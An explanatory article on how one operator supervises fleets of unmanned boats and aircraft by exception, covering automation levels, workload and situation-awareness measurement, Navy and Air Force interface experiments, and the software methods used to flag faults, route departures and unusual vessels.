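# One Operator, Many Unmanned Vehicles: Supervision by Exception and the Evidence on Workload, Trust and Over-Reliance

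## What does it mean to supervise vehicles by exception?

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground robot with no one aboard. The person responsible for it, the operator, often has more than one vehicle to look after. In supervision by exception, software monitors all the vehicles, and the operator turns to one of them mainly when an alert indicates a possible problem. The older arrangement is continuous monitoring, in which the operator keeps scanning every vehicle's displays and finds problems unaided.

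Both are forms of supervisory control, a concept that the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan did most to develop. A machine under supervisory control has sensors, actuators and a computer, and can act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person watches it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) addressed underwater work. To remove a nut from a bolt on the seabed, an operator can steer every movement of a mechanical arm with a joystick. Under supervisory control, the operator instead programs the sequence once (grasp, turn, pull, test whether the nut has come free, repeat), starts it and watches.

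Olson and Wuennenberg's *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* applies Sheridan's model to unmanned aircraft. In this model, one computer shows the operator the vehicle's status and accepts goals such as a waypoint, an altitude or a speed. A second computer turns those goals into commands to the control surfaces and engine. The operator has five jobs: planning a change, "teaching" it to the automation by entering the right targets, monitoring what follows, intervening if it goes badly, and learning from the result.

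Someone flying by hand needs attitude, altitude and airspeed from moment to moment, but a supervisor has more use for the automation's mode, its current target and how closely the vehicle's behaviour matches what the supervisor expected. Olson and Wuennenberg also warned, based on research on automated airliners, that pilots tend to check the displays just after entering a command, and that a deviation that does not show up in that first look can be hard to catch later. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already noted that such work gives people a great deal of responsibility but very little to do.

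### From several people per vehicle to several vehicles per person

Crews of two or three people for a single robot mark one end of the range in practice. That ratio becomes expensive as fleets grow. The US Navy had four small unmanned surface vessels at the start of 2025 and close to 400 by the end of the year, according to Rear Admiral Christopher Alexander, whom DefenseScoop's *Navy ramping up sea drone arsenal* quoted; he expected unmanned systems to make up about 45% of the surface force by 2045. At two or three people per boat, 400 boats at sea together would need 800 to 1,200 operators on every watch. (Alexander was counting hulls. His figures do not show how many boats the Navy gives to one person, and officials were still working out how to operate them.)

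Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) point out in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that managers have other reasons to want fewer people per vehicle, including lower training and manpower costs. Draper and van Breda, introducing the work of a NATO task group on highly automated vehicles, described a future interface through which a single supervisor would control several vehicles and have to judge quickly whether the vehicles' own decisions were appropriate. The standards body ASTM has described one person overseeing numerous aircraft and handling only what the automation cannot.

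Whether one person can supervise many vehicles depends on which tasks that person keeps. Porat and colleagues use a model with three nested control loops. The innermost keeps the vehicle stable, the middle one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as a camera. Stabilising an aircraft by hand takes much of the operator's attention, so on this model an operator with many vehicles has to work mostly in the outermost loop and leave routine work in the other two to automation. Health monitoring, such as checking for an overheating engine or a fading radio link, applies to all three loops and is still needed when the flying is automatic.

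Porat and colleagues measured the workload of monitoring aircraft health. Five operators, each with four to seven years' experience of military unmanned aircraft, supervised five simulated aircraft from a mock control room. They first followed the operational practice of the time, calling up one aircraft's form at a time and comparing 13 health readings with the permitted ranges on a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators were exhausted in under an hour and could not imagine taking on a sixth aircraft.

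The researchers then put all five forms on screen together and had the software mark each reading as intact, warning or fault. Checking an aircraft now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults early, after about five seconds on average. They were no quicker at finding a fault's source or at spotting an aircraft that had strayed from its route. The experiment was small, and it changed two things at once, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of having every form in view. The same five people also worked under both conditions, at least a month apart, and may have improved with practice. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a mark on an engine temperature shows the operator where to look, but the operator still has to diagnose the fault.

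In a hypothetical fleet, one operator supervises five patrol boats and three aircraft for an eight-hour watch. Even with no breaks or other duties, the operator could give each vehicle only 60 minutes of undivided attention over those eight hours. At five minutes per check, a full round of the fleet takes 40 minutes, so a fault that begins just after a check can go unnoticed for more than half an hour. At two minutes per check, a round takes 16 minutes. These check times come from simulated aircraft, and boats may differ. Faster checks help, but alerts would help more because the operator would not have to wait for the next round to learn of a fault.

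### Attention and authority

The phrase "by exception" has two meanings in this literature, and writers often switch between them. The first concerns attention, meaning that the operator looks when something calls for it. The second concerns authority, meaning that the automation carries out its own decision unless the operator vetoes it in time. This second arrangement is usually called management by exception. Under the alternative, management by consent, the automation proposes an action and waits for approval.

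The two are independent, as an example shows. Suppose boat 3 in the invented fleet detects a fishing vessel on a crossing course, and its software calculates that turning to starboard would avoid it. The operator is busy with video from one of the aircraft.

Supervision by exception can be combined with management by consent. In that case, an alert sounds, the proposed turn appears on the screen, and boat 3 holds its course until the operator approves. The operator does not have to be watching boat 3 beforehand but still makes the decision. The danger is delay, because boat 3 keeps heading for the fishing vessel if the operator is slow to leave the video or two other boats raise alerts in the same minute.

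If both choices are reversed, the software raises no alert. It shows a thirty-second countdown on boat 3's own display, then turns the boat unless the operator cancels. This is management by exception, but the operator still has to monitor the boats continuously, because only someone who happens to be looking at boat 3's display will see the countdown. The boat will probably avoid the fishing vessel, but if the turn takes it toward a sandbank, the operator has no practical chance to use the veto.

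Many designs combine the two by announcing the countdown with an alert, which may be why the meanings are confused. The *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024), from JARUS, a group of aviation regulators, uses both. It first uses the authority sense, calling for a move to "management by exception" from "management by permission", in which airspace users need a clearance from air traffic control for every change they make. Shortly afterwards, under the heading "Management by Exception", it uses the attention sense, describing automation that alerts people to events it cannot resolve by itself.

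Automation bias is a form of over-reliance in which people accept a computer's answer without checking it. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell found signs of it among operators whose decision support worked by management by exception. This is a reason for caution about software that decides, but it is much weaker evidence about operators who wait for alerts and then make every decision themselves.

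### Consent, exception and the levels of automation

Olson and Wuennenberg took their definitions of consent and exception from a scheme by Charles Billings, a specialist in aviation automation, which runs from direct manual control to fully autonomous operation. They applied each of its modes to collision avoidance. Under consent, the aircraft needs the operator's approval before it manoeuvres, so the designer has to give the operator enough information and time to judge the proposal. Research they cite suggests that this may be hard under time pressure, and approval given without time to think has little value. Under exception, the aircraft manoeuvres and the operator may step in afterwards. This removes the wait for approval but may be harder for the operator, who has to recognise what the aircraft is doing, work out why, and have some means of stopping it.

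An experiment by Ruff and colleagues, summarised by Porat and colleagues, suggests that more automation does not always help one person manage several vehicles better. In a simulated target-finding task with several remotely operated vehicles, management by consent gave better performance than either manual control or management by exception.

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report also contains the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. The table paraphrases the version that became standard after Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

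| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
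| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. The version in which an aircraft manoeuvres first and the operator steps in afterwards is closer to level 7. Levels 7 to 9 differ mainly in how much the human is told, while the computer's authority to act hardly changes. The scale therefore measures authority for most of its length and information near the top, which is one source of the confusion over "by exception".

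Parasuraman and colleagues replaced the single ladder with four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. For boat 3, these are picking up the fishing vessel on radar, predicting a collision, choosing the turn and moving the rudder. Supervision by exception requires a lot of automation in acquiring and analysing information, because software has to detect a problem before it can alert anyone, but none in choosing the turn. Management by exception requires automation in both choosing the turn and carrying it out.

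A more recent scale, from the JARUS (2023) methodology for unmanned aircraft, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and explicitly separates continuous monitoring from supervision by exception. EU Drone Port's summary, *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, illustrates the scale with airspeed. At level 3, the machine sets the airspeed and the pilot supervises continuously. At level 4, "Manage by Exception", the machine sets the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it breaches preset limits. The pilot need not watch in real time but must be available to step in. Level 4 therefore combines both meanings of supervision by exception, since the machine acts without needing approval and the pilot looks when alerted.

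JARUS cautions in its white paper that automation levels can oversimplify, because designers automate individual functions and then combine them into a system. Boat 3 might hold its speed at level 4 while a person reads its camera images without help. Calling the whole boat "level 4" would hide the work that takes up most of the operator's time.

### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is how much of the operator's mental and perceptual capacity the task takes up. The commonest measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly the task went. In the full version the operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks the one in each pair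 that contributed more to the workload. If $r_i$ is the rating for item $i$ and $w_i$ the number of times the operator picked it, the score is

$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, so scores from different experiments aren't always comparable. Operators also give the ratings afterward, so a score of 50 for an eight-hour watch could mean eight moderately busy hours, or seven dull ones and one in which three boats needed help at once.

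Physiological sensors can pick up that kind of variation. Researchers record heart rate and its variability, pupil size, eye movements or electrical activity at the scalp, all of which tend to change as mental effort rises. The sensors record continuously without interrupting the operator, but their data are harder to interpret, because a brighter screen changes pupil size and anxiety changes heart rate whether or not the task is more demanding.

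The engineer Mica Endsley described situation awareness as having three levels: noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers usually test it with probe questions. In the standard technique, they freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens, ask the operator about the simulated situation and compare the answers with the simulator's records. For the invented fleet, "Where is boat 3?" would test noticing, "Which boats are off their planned routes?" would test understanding, and "Which aircraft will have to turn back first?" would test anticipation.

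An experiment needs to measure both workload and situation awareness, because the two can fall together. An operator who has heard no alert for two hours may report very little workload but have only a vague idea of where the boats are. Measuring workload alone would make this look like a success. Situation awareness is harder to test outside a simulator, because researchers can't pause real vehicles while they ask questions. They can instead question the operator during the watch, with the displays still visible, and time the answers, but a question about a particular boat prompts the operator to look at it.

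## How does a command interface let one person oversee several vehicles?

An operator responsible for five boats and three aircraft can't keep eight sets of instruments in view. The workstation therefore has to summarize the whole fleet and let the operator quickly open the details of any one vehicle when an alert sounds. Most workstations combine the same few parts, usually spread over two or more monitors.

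### The parts of the workstation

The shared map shows where each vehicle is, its planned route, and nearby traffic and hazards. The operator uses it to answer questions about the whole fleet, such as which boat is closest to the harbour mouth. Designers can easily get the map's orientation wrong. *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations* (Osga, McWilliams and colleagues, 2013) describes a US Navy project whose early design lined the map up with the boat's camera view, so that the chart moved as the boat turned. Four sonar technicians who had trained on the boats reviewed drawings of this design and objected that they would lose their bearings. They also wanted to be able to find their own ship at a glance, because they thought of the boat as something the ship had sent out rather than as their own viewpoint.

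A status panel for each vehicle shows its fuel, engine readings, speed, radio link and control mode. A task list shows each job, its deadline and the vehicles working on it. The alert queue keeps each alert on the screen until the operator resolves it.

Sensor video can reveal things that radar misses, such as a floating oil drum, but looking for them takes time. Osga's team tracked eye movements during a search for a single dark pixel on an otherwise empty simulated horizon. Over 24 trials, finding it took an average of 18 fixations, or about 5.3 seconds. At that rate, an operator would need about 27 seconds to search the forward views of five boats once, and a boat at 20 knots covers about 270 metres in that time. This is only a rough estimate, because most real obstacles look bigger than one pixel but real seas have waves and glare.

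The last part of the interface is the controls for taking over. The Navy's boats had three control modes. In waypoint mode, the boat followed a stored route. In vector mode, it held a heading and speed the operator set. In teleoperation, the operator steered by hand. Someone steering one boat by hand can do little for the other seven vehicles, so handing a boat back to the automation needs to be as easy as taking it over.

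### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the engine of boat 2 begins to overheat while the operator is watching video from an aircraft. Software detects the problem, perhaps by comparing the temperature with a fixed limit. The operator sees nothing yet and can do nothing about the problem, except through any limits set before the watch.

The software then has to rank the alert against any others. Suppose boat 2's engine will fail in ten minutes, and dealing with it will take the operator eight. Moments later, boat 3 warns that it will hit a fishing vessel in four minutes. Approving a turn takes one minute. If the software lists alerts in order of arrival and the operator follows that order, boat 3 hits the fishing vessel while the operator is still busy with the engine. If the software sorts by deadline, the operator approves the turn first and finishes with the engine at about minute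 nine, before it fails.

When there isn't time for everything, the software needs to sort by some measure of how serious each failure would be as well as by deadline, because losing an engine is better than hitting a fishing vessel. The operator should be able to see the deadlines and change the order, since the software may have no record that boat 2 is on its way to a person in the water.

Next, the station has to get the operator's attention and identify the vehicle. The final version of the Navy's interface flashed a large icon in the affected boat's part of the screen and spoke a message such as "USV One, high engine temperature" (USV stands for unmanned surface vehicle). One boat had a man's voice and the other a woman's. This suits two boats, but an operator would probably struggle to tell eight voices apart. The operator can acknowledge the alert, which ideally stops the sound but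 leaves the entry in the queue, because the engine is still hot.

To diagnose the fault, the operator opens boat 2's status panel and looks at how the temperature has changed. The cause might be a blocked cooling intake, a long run at high speed or a bad sensor. Diagnosis can easily be the slowest step, and the redesigned display that Porat and colleagues tested did not speed it up.

If diagnosis requires video, the operator also has to work out where the new camera is and which way it points. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an Air Force simulator experiment on switching between the cameras of two unmanned aircraft. In one condition, the picture changed instantly. In the other two, the view appeared to fly out of the first camera's scene to about 12,000 feet above the second aircraft, then down into the second camera's scene. This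 transition took several seconds, but it helped participants decide where to move the camera next. The results favoured the version in which participants could look around from the high viewpoint and choose when to descend. The fully automatic version stayed at that height for only two seconds, so the advantage may have come from the extra time to look, and Ruff and Calhoun recommended further research.

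The station may then propose an action, such as stopping the engine. The operator can approve it, choose another, take over by hand or leave the problem for later. A proposal does not always save time. In another of the Air Force experiments, participants supervising one or three simulated aircraft took longer over a routing task when it was highly automated, because the software was sometimes wrong and they stopped to check it. A proposal to stop boat 2's engine would be quicker to check if the station showed the temperature trend and the boat's drift toward shallow water beside it.

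The operator closes an alert by confirming that the action worked and that the boat has gone back to its job. In the Navy's simulator script, an engine overheated and the operator had to shut down both engines, wait for the alarm to clear, restart them and resume the route. A little later the alarm came back. If an alert disappears as soon as the operator clicks on it, a boat can be left drifting with its engines off and no reminder on the screen. A good queue keeps the alert open until the temperature is normal and the boat is under way in the right mode.

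### Organising the display by vehicle or by task

The simplest way to build a station for several vehicles is to repeat the single-vehicle display. When the Navy researchers needed a two-boat version of their existing interface, they put two copies of the status displays and camera windows side by side and added the second boat to the map. The specialists they consulted said sailors could have expected a similar interface if they had to control two boats "tomorrow".

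A display organised by vehicle works well for questions about one vehicle, such as diagnosing a fault, because all the information about that vehicle is in one place. It works less well for following a mission. Suppose boats 1 and 4 are searching a channel with help from an aircraft, and boat 4 breaks down. Its panel shows that it has stopped, but the operator has to check the other two vehicles' panels to work out how this affects the search.

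A display organised by task would list the channel search as a single item. When boat 4 stops, that item could show that the search will now finish 40 minutes late and that boat 5 is free to help. This is much closer to the decision the operator has to make. But the operator still needs boat 4's status panel to find out why the boat stopped, so a station for a large fleet needs both kinds of display and a quick way to switch between them.

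There is little direct evidence that task displays help. Osga and colleagues cite research by Barnes and colleagues in which two-person teams did better when they divided the work by role than when each person took a vehicle. That fits the idea of organising work around tasks, but it concerns sharing work between people, which a single operator can't do. The Navy project's sketch of a task-centred display showed current and planned tasks alongside the spoken reports the operator had to give the commander. In the simulator tests, the windows for mission events and analysis were inactive, so the results can't show whether that part of the design would have helped.

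Some task displays use a timeline, which lets an operator see when two boats will reach decision points in the same minute and slow one down in advance. Cummings and Guerlain applied the idea to Tomahawk missiles in flight, marking the "windows of opportunity" in which an operator could best attend to each decision. However, Osga and colleagues cite work by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan in which operators of several unmanned aircraft had aids that predicted busy periods. These operators tended to fixate on perfecting the future schedule and neglected problems that needed solving soon.

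The Air Force added timelines to its Vigilant Spirit Control Station (VSCS), which it developed for research on one operator controlling several aircraft. Ruff and Calhoun describe one prototype for surveillance and another for several vehicles working together against a target that might soon move or disappear. Both kinds of mission depend on timing across vehicles, which is hard to read from a map because aircraft whose routes cross may pass the crossing an hour apart.

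### Calling a play

With displays organised by task, the operator must still assign vehicles and plan routes. With a playbook, software does most of this work. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the idea for supervisory control, borrowing it from team sports, in which a captain calls a named play and each player already knows what it involves. A fleet operator might call "search area", draw a box on the map and add that the search must finish by noon.

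The software works out which vehicles have a suitable sensor and enough fuel, assigns them, plans their routes and shows the plan on the map. The operator can approve the plan, change part of it (by keeping boat 5 in reserve, for instance) or cancel it. Once the play is running, the software checks progress and raises an alert if the plan will no longer work. This is management by consent at the start and supervision by exception afterward, although a designer could also let the software replace a failed vehicle without the operator's approval.

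The software's assignment of vehicles to tasks can look wrong to the operator even when it is good. Suppose the operator calls a play to inspect a pier and a channel. Boat 1 could reach the pier in 4 minutes or the channel in 6, and boat 2 could reach the pier in 5 or the channel in 12. Boat 1 is closer to the pier, but if it goes there, the channel inspection can't start until boat 2 arrives after 12 minutes. If boat 1 goes to the channel and boat 2 to the pier, both inspections start within 6 minutes. An operator who sees boat 1 pass the pier might think the software has made a mistake and cancel the plan, unless the screen shows the arrival times. Experiments on this kind of transparency have tested how much explanation operators need.

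Ruff and Calhoun describe Air Force experiments in which participants carried out the two main steps of a play, first assigning new imaging tasks to simulated aircraft and then rerouting the aircraft, with either low or high automation for each step. Participants completed both steps faster when the levels of automation were similar than when one was high and the other low. They had reported fairly low workload, so the researchers ran a busier version. Participants again performed better on several tasks when the levels matched, and the researchers found further evidence of mode errors, in which an operator acts on a false belief about how the automation is set.

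This gives some support to playbooks, because a play automates assignment and routing together. It does not support automating as much as possible, because matching low levels of automation also counted as similar. It also suggests a risk in letting operators adjust the automation of every step separately, because that gives them more settings to remember.

The best-known station built around plays is probably IMPACT (the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), which the Air Force Research Laboratory developed with Army and Navy laboratories in the 2010s. A single operator used it to defend a military base with 12 simulated aircraft, ground robots and boats, and could call plays by voice or on screen. A simulated boat fouls its propeller or loses its radio link only if someone programs it to, so a play that runs smoothly in simulation could need much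 more attention at sea.

### How the Navy redesigned its boat-control station

The Navy project is a useful case because its researchers tested successive versions of an interface on sailors, most of them from units due to operate the unmanned boats. The project began with the Multi-robot Operator Control Unit (MOCU), which a Navy laboratory in San Diego began developing in 2000 to control land, sea and air vehicles. The Navy planned to carry unmanned boats on its Littoral Combat Ships, which have small crews, so one person might have to run more than one boat.

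In July 2008, six sailors worked through basic tasks with MOCU while thinking aloud. The main fault was the lack of clear visual or audible signs of which control mode a boat was in. The sailors made many errors, both by doing the wrong thing and by failing to act, and they often had trouble finding the function they needed. The use of colour was also inconsistent. Only equipment alarms flashed red, but five buttons along the bottom of the screen stayed red during normal operation. To avoid an obstacle, an operator had to notice it on the upper screen, make several mouse selections on the lower one, then look up again to check that the boat was turning.

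The researchers swapped the two screens, putting the video on the lower one because operators looked at it most. They joined the left, forward and right camera images into one wide view like a windscreen. They also drew radar contacts onto the video at the correct bearing, so operators had less need to look back and forth between the video and the map. An Xbox controller replaced much of the mouse work, so an operator could swerve by pushing a joystick without looking away from the obstacle.

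Testing exposed new problems, which the researchers fixed in version 3.1. In version 3, a boat stayed in teleoperation and coasted to a stop when the operator let go of the joystick. In version 3.1, the boat returned to its previous mode, so an operator who swerved around a sailboat no longer had to remember to restart the route. Operators had also put boats into reverse by accident, so the researchers moved reverse to a menu. Some sailors had left a movable camera pointing sideways and later mistook its picture for the view ahead. The researchers added a direction indicator and let operators return the camera to its home position by pushing its joystick.

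The team left sound out of the alerts in version 3 because of user feedback. Operators then missed too many alarms, so version 3.1 added the spoken messages and the larger flashing icons. User complaints can help identify problems with an interface, but this episode is a reason to check users' preferences against their performance.

Thirty-two Navy sailors took part in the main simulator tests, each using one version of the interface with one or two boats. After about half an hour of training, they guided the boats toward a mission area, reported what they saw, dealt with alarms and avoided other vessels. The table gives the share of responses that the researchers scored as correct.

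| | Original, one boat (4 sailors) | Original, two boats (6 sailors) | Version 3.1, two boats (10 sailors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 58% | 33% or 38% | 95% |
| Collision avoidance | 83% | 50% | slightly under 84% |
| All tasks | 86% | 65% | 89% |

(Osga and colleagues give both figures for alarms with two boats on the original interface.)

Adding a second boat to the original interface made performance much worse, but sailors with two boats on version 3.1 dealt with alarms far better than sailors with one boat on the original. A bad interface can evidently hurt performance more than an extra boat does, so any claim about how many vehicles a person can handle is hard to interpret without knowing which interface they used.

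The exact percentages are less reliable because the groups were small and contained different people. The statistical tests also probably made the differences look more certain than they were, because they treated repeated responses from one sailor as independent and the comparison group's success rate as exact. Osga and colleagues credit the spoken messages for most of the improvement in alarm response between versions 3 and 3.1. They are probably right, but the icons changed at the same time.

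The 95% alarm score measures only whether sailors noticed an alarm and reported it within ten seconds. A researcher playing the mission supervisor then gave them instructions, such as shutting down the engines, so the score doesn't show how well they would have diagnosed the fault and chosen what to do.

Collisions remained a problem. In the two-boat scenario, one boat's radar did not work, and the briefing told sailors to watch its cameras closely. With version 3.1, sailors avoided every vessel that radar or another sensor detected as well as video, but failed to avoid half of those that appeared only on video. Many sailors stopped watching the forward view for long periods while they dealt with alarms or other distractions. Two saw the other vessel before the collision but did nothing, because without a radar contact they weren't sure it was a threat.

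This result is a problem for supervision by exception. The improved alerts helped with problems the software could detect, but sailors still had to monitor the boats continuously to find the others, and alarms on one boat drew their attention away from the other boat's video. Osga and colleagues concluded that better sensors and obstacle avoidance might still be necessary before one person could safely run several boats in cluttered water. They never tested the interface with two real boats because the project had limited funds and only one boat.

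### Common controls and plain-language commands

MOCU was one of several attempts to replace separate control stations for each type of vehicle. Another is the Navy's Common Control System, which provides shared software and a common layout for different unmanned vehicles, so operators don't have to learn a new station for each. In late 2015, the Navy used it to command an underwater test vehicle in Puget Sound. This tested whether the software could run a new kind of vehicle, but not whether one person could run several.

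The Pentagon's current project would go further by using software to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. In January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) opened a competition worth up to $100 million for this software, called an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose autonomous warfare group helped launch the competition, wanted people to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus". He also said that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why.

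Plain-language commands spare the operator from learning a menu, but some of the difficulty shifts to interpreting them. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes a sample command, from the guidance to companies, that tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo". A human crew would probably understand this, but software has to determine what counts as a threat and which vehicle will watch the line, perhaps with a sensor that drains the battery it is supposed to save. The command also doesn't specify what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses.

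With a command like this, the operator writes an exception rule in the middle of a mission. A playbook limits misunderstandings because someone has defined each play in advance. A plain-language interface can accept requests that no designer foresaw, but the operator needs to see how the software interpreted them. It could show Line Bravo on the map, list the contacts it would treat as threats and ask for the missing instruction before any vehicle moves. Doing this for every command would use up some of the time saved by speaking.

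The guidance also requires the software to work when radio links come and go, and to give operators a realistic picture of communications to prevent "false assumptions of control". Suppose boat 4 loses its link just before the operator orders it to stop. Its symbol stays at the last known position on the map, so a busy operator could easily think the boat has obeyed. Showing the age of the position and marking the order as unconfirmed would make this mistake less likely.

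Researchers have begun exploring similar designs for underwater vehicles. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes studies in which one operator would give general guidance to a supervising software agent, which would then create tasks, assign roles and coordinate the team. Commercial products such as Anduril's Lattice already let operators give autonomous systems high-level tasks, though not mainly through plain language, according to the article.

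Breaking Defense reports that on January 8, 2026, in a live experiment called Swarm Forge, a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said a single operator chose the targets and left the details to the software. The demonstration shows that one person can start a coordinated action by four aircraft. It is weak evidence about supervision, because a strike that lasts seconds gives the operator little to monitor and few alerts to handle.

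The orchestrator competition could provide better evidence. Companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days of selection, and harder stages were due over about the next six months. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Department of War announced progress on November 19, 2026, and that a Navy official said the work was producing capabilities that "cut operator workload". ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* adds that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether they reduced workload. The department plans to publish results only when the competition ends. In its announcement, it did not say how many vehicles each operator controlled, how the evaluators measured workload or how often the software misunderstood a command.

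## How does software decide what to flag?

In the invented fleet of five boats and three aircraft, an alert can mean three things. A vehicle may have a fault, such as an overheating engine on boat 2. A healthy vehicle may have departed from its plan, perhaps because a current is pushing it off its route. Or its sensors may have picked up something unusual nearby, such as a cargo ship stopped in a shipping lane. Software can check for any of these using fixed rules, statistical models of normal behaviour or detectors trained on examples. Unusual events around the vehicle are the hardest to detect, because designers know how a boat's engine should behave but have no specification for other people's ships.

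### Faults in the vehicle

The simplest detector compares a reading with a fixed limit. For example, the software might check every second or so whether the coolant temperature is above 95°C. Designers usually require the temperature to stay above the limit for perhaps 30 seconds, because a single extreme reading is more often caused by an electrical glitch than by a hot engine. They may also keep the alert on until the temperature falls below 90°C, so that a temperature hovering around 95°C doesn't trigger it repeatedly.

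Fixed limits are easy to explain and test, but they ignore context. Suppose boat 2's engine normally runs at 70°C when idling and 90°C at full speed. A reading of 85°C at idle suggests a blocked cooling intake, yet it is well below the limit. To catch it, engineers can record healthy runs, fit a model that predicts temperature from engine speed and sea temperature, and measure how widely healthy readings scatter around the prediction. The software then scores each new reading $x$ against the prediction $\hat{x}$ and the usual scatter $\sigma$:

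$$z = \frac{x - \hat{x}}{\sigma}$$

With a prediction of 70°C and a scatter of 4°C, a reading of 85°C scores 3.75. A limit of 3 would raise an alert.

A limit of 3 can still produce many false alarms across a fleet. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of healthy readings fall outside the limit in either direction. The operators in Porat and colleagues' experiment had 13 health readings per aircraft. Checking 13 readings on eight vehicles once a minute makes 6,240 checks an hour, which would produce about 17 false alarms an hour. Requiring two abnormal readings in a row would cut this to about one a day if successive errors were independent, but a sensor that reads high at noon tends to read high a minute later, so the real improvement would usually be smaller.

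A neural network can check many sensors together. One common type, an autoencoder, learns to compress a set of readings and then rebuild it. Engineers train it only on healthy data, so it tends to rebuild unhealthy combinations badly, and the size of the error is the score. This can catch a normal temperature paired with an oddly low coolant pressure, which separate limits on each sensor would miss. But a single score for the whole engine gives the operator less help in finding the fault.

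### Departures from the plan

Software detects a departure from the plan by comparing the vehicle's position with its planned route and calculating how far off it is and how late it will be. A rule might raise an alert if boat 4 strays more than 50 metres from its route, or if it will reach the next waypoint more than five minutes late, even if it is exactly on its route.

A rule like this misses small errors that persist. A running total can catch them:

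$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the distance off the route in metres at minute $t$, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary wandering. With an allowance of 10 metres, a boat that stays 15 metres off its route adds 5 to the total every minute, so the total reaches a limit of 50 after ten minutes, whereas the 50-metre rule would never flag the boat. Developers can also train a model on the boat's past responses to its controls. If the boat keeps turning left when the model predicts a right turn, the steering is more likely to be the cause than the current.

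Some departures from the plan are deliberate. If boat 3 turns to avoid a fishing vessel, the monitoring software needs a record that the turn was ordered, or it will alert the operator to a correct maneuver. Comparing a boat's movements with the plan also can't reveal a bad plan. A boat that follows its route onto an uncharted sandbank raises no alert until it stops.

### Unusual things in the world

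To detect vessels in camera images, developers train a neural network on thousands of pictures in which people have marked and named the vessels. The network then draws boxes around the vessels in each new frame and gives each box a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, links the rest from frame to frame, and may require an object to appear several times before treating it as a detection. It can then compare the object with radar contacts or with the kinds of vessel the mission is looking for, and raise an alert if a rule applies. The network may fail to box a dangerous object, such as an oil drum, if it resembles nothing in the training pictures.

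*The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, describes a 2025 demonstration for the Pentagon's Joint Staff in which three unmanned boats ran software of this kind on camera, infrared and radar data. One boat recognised a simulated threat vessel and relayed the contact to the others, and the boats moved to intercept it. The article calls this a significant breakthrough but doesn't report how many threat vessels the software missed or how many harmless ones it flagged.

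Software can also judge a ship by its track, the series of positions it has passed through. Most track detectors use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), by which ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course by radio so that others can avoid them. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026) lists five kinds of anomaly that can be found in such data: leaving the usual route, unexpected activity, arriving late at a port, coming close to another vessel, and entering a forbidden zone. To detect entry into a forbidden zone, the software only has to check which side of a line on the map the ship is on. To detect a departure from the usual route, it first needs a description of what ships usually do.

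Rules can still narrow a large number of ships to a manageable list. *Signals in the Swarm*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, began with 12,000 vessels near Taiwan on days likely to coincide with Chinese naval drills. Filtering left 315 Chinese-flagged ships identified in the data as fishing vessels, and the analysts' framework flagged 128 of these as probably working covertly for the state. The count alone can't show how many of the 128 were simply fishing.

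### How TREAD learned normal routes

TREAD (Traffic Route Extraction and Anomaly Detection), which a NATO research centre published in 2013, builds its description of normal traffic from AIS reports alone. It first finds where ships stop and where they enter or leave the monitored area. It clusters points that have enough neighbours within a set distance, so a port appears as a dense patch of stops, and treats isolated points as noise. TREAD then uses the ships that travelled between the ports and the entry and exit points to connect them into routes, and records the positions, speeds and courses typical of each route.

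When a new ship appears, TREAD calculates how well its recent track fits each compatible route and weights the result by how common that route is. It flags the ship if even the best fit is below a threshold $T$:

$$\max_k \; P(\text{track} \mid \text{route}_k)\, P(\text{route}_k) < T$$

If a ship makes two U-turns inside a shipping lane, its position stays normal but its course is wrong for the lane, so its score falls. The score recovers once the ship rejoins the flow of traffic.

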